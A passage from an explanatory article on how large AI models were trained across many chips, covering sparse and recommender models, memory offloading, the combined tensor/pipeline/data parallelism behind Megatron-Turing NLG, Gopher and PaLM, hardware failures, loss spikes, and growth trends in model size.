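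Moving parameters between main memory and the GPUs caused most of the slowdown. Lin and colleagues therefore moved only as many layers as necessary and kept the rest on the GPUs. In a test with 78 billion parameters on eight GPUs, keeping half the layers in GPU memory cut the step time from 89 to 45 seconds. Even with main memory, the servers could not have held the full model at the standard 16 bytes per parameter. If each GPU had 32 GB, the 64 servers had about 64 TB of main and GPU memory combined, or 6.4 bytes per parameter.

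Lin and colleagues do not state how many parameters were active. They divided the experts in each layer into 80 groups. About 1.2 billion parameters were active if each token went to one expert per layer, or about 79 billion if it went to one expert in every group.

There is also less evidence of a benefit than for GShard or Switch. The model's loss fell faster per training example than the loss of Alibaba's earlier trillion-parameter sparse model, and much faster per day than when Lin and colleagues trained at full size from the start. They did not compare it with a dense model, and they left open how well it performs on practical tasks.

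### Recommender systems

Companies use recommender models to predict, for example, whether a user will click on an advertisement. Much of the input identifies particular users, pages or posts. The model stores a row of numbers for each one in lookup tables called embedding tables. To process an example, it looks up the relevant rows, adds together rows from the same table, and passes the sums to a small dense network. Almost all the parameters are table entries, and each example uses very few of them.

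*Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes three models that Facebook (now Meta) used in its services. The largest had 12 trillion parameters, more than any other model in Epoch AI's 2021 survey of 139 machine-learning systems. At 256 numbers per row, that many parameters would fill about 47 billion rows of a lookup table.

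The model performs only 5 million operations per example, equivalent to about 2.5 million active parameters. A smaller Facebook model, with 793 billion parameters, performs 638 million operations per example. The larger model therefore has 15 times as many parameters but does less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

Mudigere and colleagues trained these models on up to 128 A100 GPUs with a system called Neo, which can divide each table in several ways:

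- It can place whole tables on different GPUs, which then exchange the results by all-to-all, as in expert parallelism.
- It can split a table that is too large for one GPU by rows. The GPUs then have to add up their partial sums.
- It can split a table with long rows by columns.
- It can copy small tables to every GPU.

The 12 trillion entries take up 24 TB as 16-bit numbers, but the 128 GPUs had about 5 TB of memory. Neo can keep tables in the servers' main memory or on solid-state drives, and uses GPU memory as a cache for the rows in use. It also saves memory with an optimizer that stores one number per row, whereas Adam stores two per parameter.

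The system processed 1.7 million examples per second. Even if the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, the 128 GPUs together performed about 26 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single A100. At that rate, the system would take nearly 400 years to match GPT-3's training compute. Speed in this kind of training depends mainly on memory and communication.

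Facebook's previous system ran on CPUs with asynchronous parameter servers, and adding machines made its gradients too stale. Neo used synchronous updates and was 40 times as fast on the 793-billion-parameter model.

*Persia* (2021) describes an open-source system for recommender models that can scale to 100 trillion parameters on Google's cloud service. In tests that included tasks from the Chinese video company Kwai, it was up to 7.12 times as fast as other systems. The 100-trillion figure is the system's capacity, not the size of a recommender in use.

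### Memory outside the accelerator

Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, extended the third stage of ZeRO, which divides all model states among the GPUs, to main memory and solid-state drives. They tested it on 32 DGX-2 servers with 512 V100s. They count 20 bytes per parameter, four more than usual, because they include a 32-bit copy of the gradients. The servers could then hold the following:

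| Memory | Capacity of 32 servers | Parameters at 20 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 16 TB | 0.8 trillion |
| Main memory | 48 TB | 2.4 trillion |
| Solid-state drives | 896 TB | 45 trillion |

The largest model they ran had 32 trillion parameters. Its model states take up 640 TB, which only the drives could hold.

A V100 reads its own memory at 600 to 900 GB per second, but it gets only 1.6 GB per second from the drives when all GPUs read from them at once. ZeRO-Infinity partly makes up for this by dividing every layer's parameters among all the GPUs. Each GPU reads a small part over its own connection, and the GPUs then exchange the parts over their faster links. ZeRO-Infinity also fetches data for later layers while it computes the current one. Even so, reading all 640 TB once would take about 13 minutes. When a layer is too large for one GPU, ZeRO-Infinity splits the matrix multiplication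 into pieces and computes them one after another.

Rajbhandari and colleagues reported speeds of over 25 petaFLOP/s on the 512 GPUs, or 40 percent of their peak. The 32-trillion-parameter model was only a demonstration of capacity. At 25 petaFLOP/s, training a dense model of that size on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 73 years. A more practical use was fine-tuning, a short additional training run that adapts an existing model to a task. A single DGX-2 could fine-tune a trillion-parameter model because its drives could hold the 20 TB of model states.

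The largest parameter count came from a Chinese supercomputer with Sunway processors. Ma, He and Qiu (2022), in *BAGUALU*, describe software that trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second, using more than 37 million processor cores. They claim only the "capability to train" models with 174 trillion parameters. Their abstract does not give the number of training steps for either size.

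The press did not always make this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported that scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that would take about 2,800 TB of memory, or 29 GB for each of the machine's 96,000 nodes. The parameter count therefore mainly reflects how much memory the supercomputer has.

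### Three different rankings

If capacity demonstrations count, BaGuaLu holds the record for total parameters and ZeRO-Infinity's dense test model has the most active parameters of any system here whose count is known. Among models that developers trained for more than a demonstration, Facebook's recommender ranks first by total parameters and last by active ones. GPT-3, included for comparison, is only fifth by total parameters but leads on the other two measures:

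| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook recommender | 12 trillion (1st) | 2.5 million (6th) | About 2 × 10¹⁸ per day, duration unknown |
| M6-10T | 10 trillion (2nd) | 1.2 to 79 billion (2nd–4th) | Below 5 × 10²² (3rd–4th) |
| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion (3rd) | 1.5 billion (2nd–4th) | 8 × 10²² (2nd) |
| GShard | 600 billion (4th) | 1.5 billion (2nd–4th) | 1.3 × 10²² (3rd–4th) |
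| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion (5th) | 175 billion (1st) | 3.1 × 10²³ (1st) |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM, 2017 | 138 billion (6th) | 9.7 million (5th) | 6 × 10¹⁸ (5th) |

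## 2021 and 2022: combining the methods to train dense models of up to 540 billion parameters

By 2021, developers knew the limits of each method of distributing training. Tensor parallelism was slow across nodes, long pipelines left GPUs idle, and data parallelism could use no more copies of the model than there were sequences in a batch. In April 2021, NVIDIA researchers published rules for combining all three methods on thousands of GPUs. A year later, the largest published dense model had 540 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

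### Which method goes where

Narayanan and colleagues describe a training run by three numbers: p pipeline stages, t GPUs sharing each layer, and d copies of the model. For n GPUs,

p × t × d = n

They recommend choosing the numbers in this order:

1. Split layers over the GPUs within a node, up to the number it contains (t = 8 on their A100 servers).
2. If the model still does not fit, add pipeline stages on other nodes.
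3. Use all remaining GPUs for more copies.

The order follows from how much data each method sends. Take a model with 530 billion parameters, 105 layers and a width of 20,480. With t = 8 and p = 35, one copy occupies 280 GPUs and each stage has three layers. Eight copies use 2,240 GPUs. If they share a batch of 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, each copy processes 240 sequences one at a time. The formulas from the previous sections then give the 16-bit data that one GPU sends in a training step, not counting recomputation:

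| Method | When GPUs communicate | Numbers sent each time | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Every layer, every micro-batch | 8bsh(t − 1)/t | 423 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Every stage boundary, every micro-batch | bsh in each direction | 40 GB |
| Data parallelism | Once per step | 2(d − 1)/d × parameters on the GPU | 7 GB |

Tensor parallelism sends about ten times as much data as the pipeline, so it belongs on the fast links inside a node. Each GPU had one network card for communicating with other nodes, which ran at 25 GB per second. Sending the 423 GB for tensor parallelism over that card would take 17 seconds, and the GPU would spend most of that time waiting, because each all-reduce must finish before the next calculation can start. Sending the pipeline's 40 GB would take less than two seconds.

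Data parallelism sends the least, but each copy must first fit in memory. Beyond that point, more copies are better than more stages because they reduce idle time. Without tensor parallelism, p = n/d. For a batch of B sequences and micro-batches of b, each copy processes m = B/(bd) micro-batches. The pipeline's idle time relative to its ideal time is then

(p − 1)/m = (n − d) × b/B

which falls as d rises. With 64 GPUs and 512 micro-batches in total, two copies of 32 stages each lose 12 percent to idle time, and 32 copies of two stages lose 6 percent.

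Measurements supported the rules. On 64 GPUs, a model with 162 billion parameters trained fastest when each layer was split across the eight GPUs of a single node. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

### The interleaved schedule

In an ordinary pipeline, each GPU has one block of consecutive layers. With 16 layers on four GPUs, the first GPU has layers 1 to 4. Narayanan and colleagues gave each GPU several smaller blocks instead. With two blocks per GPU, the first GPU has layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the second has layers 3, 4, 11 and 12. Every micro-batch then passes through all four GPUs twice.

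Each visit takes half as long, so the last GPU waits for three short forward passes at the start instead of three long ones. With v blocks per GPU, the forward and backward times per block are t_f/v and t_b/v, and

idle time / ideal time = (1/v) × (p − 1)/m

For eight GPUs and 32 micro-batches, this falls from 22 percent to 11 percent with two blocks, and to 5 percent with four. But communication increases by a factor of about v, because each micro-batch crosses v times as many boundaries. The number of micro-batches must also be a multiple of the number of pipeline GPUs.

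A second change made the extra communication practical. After an all-reduce, the eight GPUs in a node all hold the same output, so a simple pipeline sends eight identical copies to the next node. Narayanan and colleagues had each GPU send a different eighth of the output through its own network card, and the receiving GPUs reassembled it over their fast links. This sped up training of a GPT-3-sized model by up to 11 percent.

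Interleaving improved speed by 10 percent or more at small batch sizes. The advantage shrank with larger batches, where the ordinary schedule has little idle time. Without the reduced network traffic, the ordinary schedule was faster at large batch sizes.

### The trillion-parameter benchmark

Narayanan and colleagues timed ten models, increasing the number of GPUs and the batch size with the number of parameters. These seven show how the division changed:

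| Parameters | GPUs | t | p | d | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 32 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 44% |
| 7.5 billion | 128 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 46% |
| 18.4 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | 32 | 43% |
| 76.1 billion | 1,024 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 45% |
| 145.6 billion | 1,536 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 47% |
| 529.6 billion | 2,520 | 8 | 35 | 9 | 52% |
| 1,008 billion | 3,072 | 8 | 64 | 6 | 52% |

Utilization rose with size because larger matrices keep a GPU busier and communication did not grow much relative to arithmetic. The percentages count recomputation as useful work. If recomputation is excluded, the largest model's utilization was about 39 percent.

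To estimate the time for a full run, Narayanan and colleagues divided the total arithmetic (8 operations per parameter per token with recomputation) by the combined speed. For P parameters, T tokens and X operations per second on each of n GPUs,

training time ≈ 8TP/(nX)

By this estimate, training a model with 1.008 trillion parameters on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days on 3,072 GPUs, each running at 163 trillion operations per second. An earlier trillion-parameter test with Microsoft's DeepSpeed combined the same three methods on fewer and older GPUs, at a speed that implied about 40 months of training. Both were demonstrations that the system could handle a model of this size. The 84-day estimate assumes that nothing fails; recovering from a failure requires a saved copy of the model's state, and each copy takes up 13.8 TB.

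### The comparison with ZeRO-3

Stage 3 of ZeRO (ZeRO-3), which divides all model states among the data-parallel GPUs, offered a simpler route to the same sizes. Narayanan and colleagues ran it in their own code and kept the batch size nearly constant as they added GPUs:

| Model | GPUs | Trillion operations per second per GPU: ZeRO-3 / combined | Days for 300 billion tokens: ZeRO-3 / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
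| 175 billion | 384 | 144 / 153 | 90 / 84 |
| 175 billion | 768 | 88 / 149 | 74 / 43 |
| 175 billion | 1,536 | 44 / 141 | 74 / 23 |
| 530 billion | 1,120 | 98 / 167 | 137 / 80 |
| 530 billion | 2,240 | 48 / 159 | 140 / 42 |

Training with ZeRO-3 was no faster on 1,536 GPUs than on 768. Each GPU had half as many sequences to process, but it still had to gather the whole model. For a model with 175 billion parameters, each GPU has to transfer about 1,050 GB in every step, regardless of the number of GPUs.

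The test is weaker evidence about ZeRO-3 at its best, because Narayanan and colleagues ran it without tensor parallelism, as they point out. Meta combined Fully Sharded Data Parallel, its version of ZeRO-3, with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism to train OPT-175B, a model it built to match GPT-3 and offer to researchers. It used no pipeline. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that training reached up to 147 trillion operations per second on each of 992 A100s, about the same speed as NVIDIA's combined method at that model size. The comparison is rough, since 147 is a maximum and may include recomputation, but pipelines were evidently not essential at 175 billion parameters on about a thousand GPUs.

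### PanGu-α and Megatron-Turing NLG

Huawei reached nearly the same arrangement as NVIDIA in the same month, with its own chips and software. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors with its MindSpore framework. They split each layer's parameters eight ways within a server, placed 16 pipeline stages on different servers in a rack, and put copies of the model in different racks. They also divided the optimizer's data among the copies, as in ZeRO.

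Halfway through the planned steps, Zeng and colleagues moved half the processors to other experiments and continued training on the remaining 1,024. The loss was still falling when they stopped, and they called the model under-trained. Its perplexity on held-out text was 15.6, compared with 17.7 for a version with 13 billion parameters. They tested learning from a few examples only on the smaller versions, so there is little evidence of what the largest one could do.

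Microsoft and NVIDIA trained the first dense model above 500 billion parameters, Megatron-Turing NLG, and announced it in October 2021. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how they combined tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM with pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. The model has the shape used in the calculation above, and each copy was split across 280 A100s. At 20 bytes per parameter, the same count as for ZeRO-Infinity, its model states take over 10 TB, or about 38 GB on each 80 GB GPU.

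Later accounts disagree on how many GPUs the run used. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, give 2,240. Brakel, Odyurt and Varbanescu (2024), in *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure*, list 2,240 in one table and 3,360 in another. Both are settings that Smith and colleagues measured:

| GPUs | Copies | Seconds per step | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Days for 270 billion tokens |
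|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 | 48 |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 | 40 |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 | 35 |

The last column is calculated from the step time and the full batch of 1,920 sequences. Smith and colleagues report 280 GPUs per copy of the model but do not specify which of the three totals the full run used, so the best-supported figure is a range of 2,240 to 3,360 GPUs.

Speed per GPU falls partly because the batch size is fixed. With 12 copies instead of eight, each pipeline receives 160 micro-batches instead of 240, and its idle time rises from 14 to 21 percent of the ideal time. That increase alone would reduce the speed from 126 to about 119, which is more than half of the measured drop.

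Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion. Without worked examples, its accuracy on LAMBADA was 76.6 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for GPT-3. The gain was much larger on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy rose from 60.5 to 78.2 percent.

### Gopher

Pipeline parallelism was less necessary on Google's TPUs than on GPU clusters. A TPU v3 pod connected 1,024 chips with fast dedicated links, whereas the fast links in NVIDIA's A100 servers connected only eight GPUs. Tensor and data parallelism could therefore cover a whole TPU pod.

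DeepMind, Google's sister company, used this for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens with 4,096 TPU v3 chips and the JAX framework. Training took 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind had therefore finished a dense model larger than GPT-3 before NVIDIA published its combined scheme, but did not describe it until a year later.

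Rae and colleagues used tensor and data parallelism within each of four pods, and a pipeline between the pods, where connections were slower. They also divided the optimizer's data as in ZeRO. To save more memory, they omitted the usual 32-bit copy of the parameters, which reduced the memory for the parameters and Adam's averages from 14 bytes per parameter to about 10. They kept small updates from disappearing by rounding up or down at random, so that the result was correct on average. They later found that training with random rounding did not fully match the quality of ordinary mixed-precision training.

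Their breakdown of chip time shows what it cost to spread the model over so many chips:

| Activity | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Main matrix multiplications | 51% |
| Recomputing activations | 17% |
| Pipeline | 9% |
| Attention | 8% |
| Tensor-parallel communication | 7% |
| Optimizer, including summing gradients | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

These figures are for a batch of 6 million tokens. Rae and colleagues used a batch of 3 million early in the run, and at that size the shares for the pipeline and optimizer were about twice as high. The largest overhead was recomputation, which could have been avoided on chips with more memory.

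### PaLM and Pathways

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. According to Narang and Chowdhery, its training run used 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods, the largest TPU configuration used for training until then. Each pod's 3,072 chips combined 12-way tensor parallelism with 256-way data parallelism. The two pods processed different examples, and the model had no pipeline stages.

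Twelve TPU v4 chips with 32 GB each could not have held a full copy of PaLM, because they have 384 GB in total and the 16-bit parameters alone take 1,080 GB. The 256 data-parallel groups must therefore have divided the model states among themselves, as in ZeRO-3. This arrangement resembles OPT-175B's more than Megatron-Turing NLG's.

Other developers also dropped pipelines on this hardware. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (2022) reports fitting models of up to 340 billion parameters on part of a TPU v4 pod without a pipeline, after an older pipeline-only framework had left chips idle too often. Pipelines can still be faster on TPUs, however. In *Pathways*, Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) found that a four-stage pipeline trained a 3-billion-parameter model 6 percent faster than splitting its layers did on the same 128 cores.

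The Pathways system let PaLM use two pods. With JAX alone, every server runs its own copy of the program and the chips exchange data only over the links inside a pod, so a run could not extend beyond one pod. Pathways uses a central controller to assign work to chips in any pod, and sends data between pods over the ordinary data-centre network.

Central control is slower if servers prepare each computation only after the previous one has finished. Since the size of every array is usually known in advance, Pathways has the servers prepare many steps in parallel while the chips are still working. On 2,048 TPU cores, computations of at least 35 milliseconds hid the controller's delay completely.

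Barham and colleagues tested the connection between pods by training a 136-billion-parameter model on two groups of 1,024 cores. The groups exchanged 1,030 GB of gradient data in each step, yet training ran at about 97 percent of the speed of a single group with 2,048 cores. The slowdown was small because data parallelism communicates only once per step, which is also why NVIDIA made it the outermost layer.

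Published utilization figures for PaLM differ because they count different work. Google's announcement gives 57.8 percent of peak, which includes recomputation, and *TPU v4* (2023) says the run sustained this for 50 days. Model FLOPs utilization, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) defines as observed throughput divided by the maximum at peak speed, leaves recomputation out. By that measure PaLM reached 46.2 percent. Brakel and colleagues list comparable figures for three earlier models. The table adds OPT-175B, and a range for Megatron-Turing NLG based on its measured speeds:

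| Model | Chips | Software | Duration | Utilization without recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | Not named | 15 days | 21% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | JAX | 38 days | 33% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | 35 to 48 days (calculated) | 27 to 30% |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | FSDP, Megatron-LM | About 2 months | Up to 35 or 47% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | Pathways, JAX | 50 days | 46% |

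Google attributes PaLM's efficiency partly to its parallelism and partly to a change in the model. Each layer computes its attention and feed-forward blocks side by side instead of one after the other, which let the compiler produce faster code. The improvement over GPT-3 came from newer chips and a different model design as well as better frameworks.

### Hardware failures

In synchronous training, one broken chip stops the whole run. The developers then have to find the faulty machine, replace it and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model states. Meta published a logbook of these interruptions for OPT-175B, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 of them in two weeks.

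Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures over the two months, and estimate more than 70 automatic restarts. They removed over 100 servers from the run, although its 992 GPUs would fill only 124 servers with eight GPUs each. At the reported peak speed, training on the planned 300 billion tokens would have taken 25 to 33 days, depending on whether that speed includes recomputation. The rest of the two months went to failures, repeated work and periods of slower training.

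BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters from the BigScience research collaboration, was trained on far fewer chips. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week on a cluster of 384 GPUs. BigScience planned to train the model on about 341 billion tokens and added 25 billion when scaling laws published during the run favoured more data.

Failures per GPU give a fairer comparison. "GPU-days" here means the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days:

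| Run | GPUs | Reported events | GPU-days per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 1,300 to 2,700 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 restarts in 2 months | 570 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 | 466 interruptions in 54 days | 1,900 |

The counts for the three runs cover somewhat different events, but they suggest that OPT's cluster was unusually unreliable. Failures also matter more in larger runs. Llama 3's failure rate per GPU was within BLOOM's range, but because it used over 40 times as many GPUs, its run stopped about every three hours.

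### Unstable training

Even when all the hardware works, the loss may suddenly jump, and sometimes it never recovers. When this happened to OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Early in the run they also lowered the cap on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

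The 16-bit number format cannot represent very small gradients, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep the gradients in range and lowers the factor when they become too big. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this factor tended to collapse towards zero when training diverged, so they chose restart points where it was still at least 1.

PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times during training. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM's developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. They therefore had to repeat roughly 2,000 steps, plus any they had run between a spike and its discovery, and even a short delay is expensive on 6,144 chips.

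Skipping data allowed PaLM to finish training, but it may not have removed the cause of the loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports experiments in which skipping batches with an unusually high loss only delayed the next spike. The paper suggests that the parameters and optimizer data have already become unstable, and a particular batch merely reveals it. Smith and colleagues had likewise found that stability depended on the learning rate, the initial parameters and Adam's settings. To reduce spikes, they made Adam average the squared gradient over a shorter period.

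The problem has continued since this generation of models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes spikes throughout the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. In the first phase, 69 percent of them occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded, and the size of the gradient indicated a coming spike only in the last ten steps before it.

### Automating the division

Developers chose the arrangements for these runs largely by hand, which required expert knowledge of both the model and the cluster. *GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a compiler that automated part of this work. As with GShard, the programmer adds a few annotations and the compiler works out how to divide the rest of the computation. GSPMD can combine several kinds of parallelism. It reached 50 to 62 percent utilization on up to 2,048 TPU v3 cores, with models of up to a trillion parameters.

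GSPMD requires a person to mark how tensors should be split. Alpa, a research system from 2022, automates the search for a way to divide the model. It considers different ways to cut the model into pipeline stages, finds an efficient way to split the operations within each stage, and selects the combination with the lowest estimated running time.

Such a search depends on accurate estimates, because timing every possible arrangement would take too long. Brakel and colleagues call predicting communication time a major open problem. Huawei's MindSpore has a module called Auto-parallel, but for PanGu-α the developers specified the division themselves, and the software inserted the necessary communication. The developers listed an automatic search as future work.

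## How fast model size and chip counts grew, and how much the frameworks explain

OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022, about 4,600 times as many. Most of the dense language models in the table were the largest when published. The 2016 LSTM was not, because it was smaller than the 2015 network above it. GPT and BERT-large also set no overall record, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* starts with them when it traces the growth of transformers.

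| Published | Model | Parameters | Accelerators | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Recurrent network | 4.1 billion, nearly all in vocabulary tables | Not known | Not known |
| February 2016 | LSTM | 3.3 billion, over 95% in vocabulary tables | 32 K40 GPUs | TensorFlow |
| June 2018 | GPT | 117 million | 8 GPUs | Data parallelism only |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | 336 million | 64 TPU chips | Data parallelism only |
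| November 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow language model | 4.9 billion | 256 TPU v2 chips | Mesh-TensorFlow |
| July 2019 | GPipe translation model | 6 billion | 16 per copy, total not known | GPipe |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 512 V100s | Megatron-LM |
| October 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | 512 TPU v3 chips | Mesh-TensorFlow |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 256 V100s | DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM |
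| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 10,000 V100s | Not named |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | 207 billion | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 | MindSpore |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | Pathways, JAX |

Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, is missing because Megatron-Turing NLG was already larger when DeepMind announced it, a year after training it.

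The first two rows make it hard to choose a starting point. Jozefowicz and colleagues, who built the LSTM, list the 2015 network for comparison. With 2,048 units, that recurrent network needs only about 4 million parameters to carry information from one word to the next, and the rest of its parameters are in the tables it uses to read and predict words. Not counting such tables, no model in the list reached a billion parameters before November 2018.

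The growth rate up to PaLM depends heavily on which model one starts from:

| Starting model | Years to PaLM | Growth in parameters | Growth in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2016 | 6.2 | 160-fold (0.36 OOM per year) | 190-fold (0.37) |
| LSTM, without vocabulary tables | 6.2 | 3,600-fold (0.58) | 190-fold (0.37) |
| GPT | 3.8 | 4,600-fold (0.96) | 770-fold (0.75) |
| Mesh-TensorFlow language model | 3.4 | 110-fold (0.60) | 24-fold (0.40) |
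| GPT-3 | 1.9 | 3.1-fold (0.26) | 0.6-fold (−0.11) |

The often-quoted rate of tenfold growth per year holds only when measured from GPT, which was small for its time. More than a quarter of the growth since GPT, measured in orders of magnitude, came in the three months between Turing-NLG and GPT-3. No later model in the table used as many chips as GPT-3.

### Counting chips

Chip counts don't account for differences in speed between old and new chips. Patterson and colleagues report how fast several generations of chips ran when training the same translation model. A P100 GPU ran at 6.7 trillion operations per second, a TPU v2 at 28.8 trillion, a TPU v3 at 61 trillion and a TPU v4 at 93 trillion, about 14 times as fast as the P100.

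The 10,000 V100s that trained GPT-3 performed about 246 petaFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. With 2,240 to 3,360 A100s, training Megatron-Turing NLG ran at about 210 to 280 petaFLOP/s, based on the step times Smith and colleagues measured. That is about the same rate with roughly a third as many chips or fewer. Most of the difference in chip count comes from the A100's peak speed, which is 2.5 times the V100's, and the rest comes from higher utilization.

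Published chip counts also contain errors. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues list 4,096 V100s for Turing-NLG and about 8,000 A100s for Megatron-Turing NLG. But NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model* gives 16 servers with 16 GPUs each for the first model, or 256 GPUs. NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, which ran the larger model, had 560 servers with eight GPUs each, or 4,480 GPUs in total. The appendix figures show the number of chips roughly doubling between the two models, while the better-supported figures show a 9- to 13-fold increase.

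Large training runs were common earlier outside language modelling. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, starts with a Google network trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 and ends with Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on 16,384 in 2024. GPU counts therefore grew by about 0.16 orders of magnitude per year, doubling every 22 months. Growth from GPT's 8 GPUs was much faster, partly because language researchers began using clusters of a size that companies already had. Akiba and Suzuki had already used 1,024 GPUs to train an image network in 2017.

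### One trend or two

A list of records leaves out most models. Villalobos and colleagues instead collected 238 notable systems of all kinds from the 1950s to 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their size:

| Systems | Number | Growth, OOM per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
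| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | No trend | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of size that the publication date explains. It is 31 percent for all systems since 2018, so the date leaves most of the variation unexplained. It is zero for the largest systems, so any doubling time for them is meaningless. The paper gives 209 months for this group, while a web summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives −14.2 months, which would mean the models were shrinking.

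Villalobos and colleagues think two groups may describe the later data better than one trend, but they warn that dividing so few points three ways risks overfitting. The division itself could also lower the slopes. If sizes followed a single rising trend with wide scatter, removing everything above 20 billion parameters would mostly remove late models, and the remaining ones would rise more slowly than the full set. The upper group would include early models only if they were unusually large for their date, which would flatten that line too. The lower slopes are therefore weak evidence of two trends, and the near-empty range between the groups is better evidence.

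A forecaster has to choose between the two descriptions. Over four years, growth of 0.9 OOM per year multiplies model size by about 4,000, growth of 0.5 OOM per year multiplies it by 100, and a flat trend leaves it unchanged. The choice also affects the explanation, since a single steep trend suggests that something kept pushing sizes up after 2018, whereas two groups suggest a jump in 2020 that other developers then matched.

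The sample favours large models. To be included, a system needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a benchmark record or an important practical use. A paper from early 2022 had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so recent models probably entered more often by setting records, which large models do more easily. Villalobos and colleagues also recorded only the largest model in each paper. Their list of large language models includes the trillion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues timed but never trained. The list also mixes dense and sparse models. Without the sparse models Switch and GShard, the size of the large language models stays flat instead of declining slightly.

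Epoch AI's data have since grown to over 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* (data retrieved November 2026). A model now qualifies as notable if it cost more than one million dollars to train. This criterion selects directly for size, so a trend fitted to the current notable models would not be comparable with the one from 2022.

An earlier Epoch AI article, by Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón (2021), estimated growth rates by eye from data on 139 systems. It put the doubling time for model size at 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. For language models after that, it gives 3 to 5 months in one passage and 4 to 8 in another. Together these correspond to 0.45 to 1.2 OOM per year, a range that includes the 2022 figure of 0.9. The 2022 paper found slower growth before the break, with a doubling time of 39 months, but its trend line starts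 in 1952 instead of 2000. Both analyses found that growth sped up, but they differ on when. The 2021 article does not settle on a cause. It suggests that researchers may have come to see the advantages of larger models, or that architectures such as the transformer may have scaled better.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Derek Jones noted in a blog post, *Growth in FLOPS used to train ML models* (2022), that the data contained very few models of intermediate size. The gap opened with GPT-3, which was ten times as large as Turing-NLG. By 2022 it had narrowed from one order of magnitude to 0.54 orders of magnitude, after DeepMind released Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and the research collective EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

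Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced it. They assumed that the size s of a system published at time t follows

log s = βt + ε

where β is the growth rate and ε is random scatter with a normal distribution. The test had three steps:

1. They estimated β and the amount of scatter from the real data.
2. They drew 238 random sizes, using the real publication dates.
3. They found the widest gap with at least ten systems on each side, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

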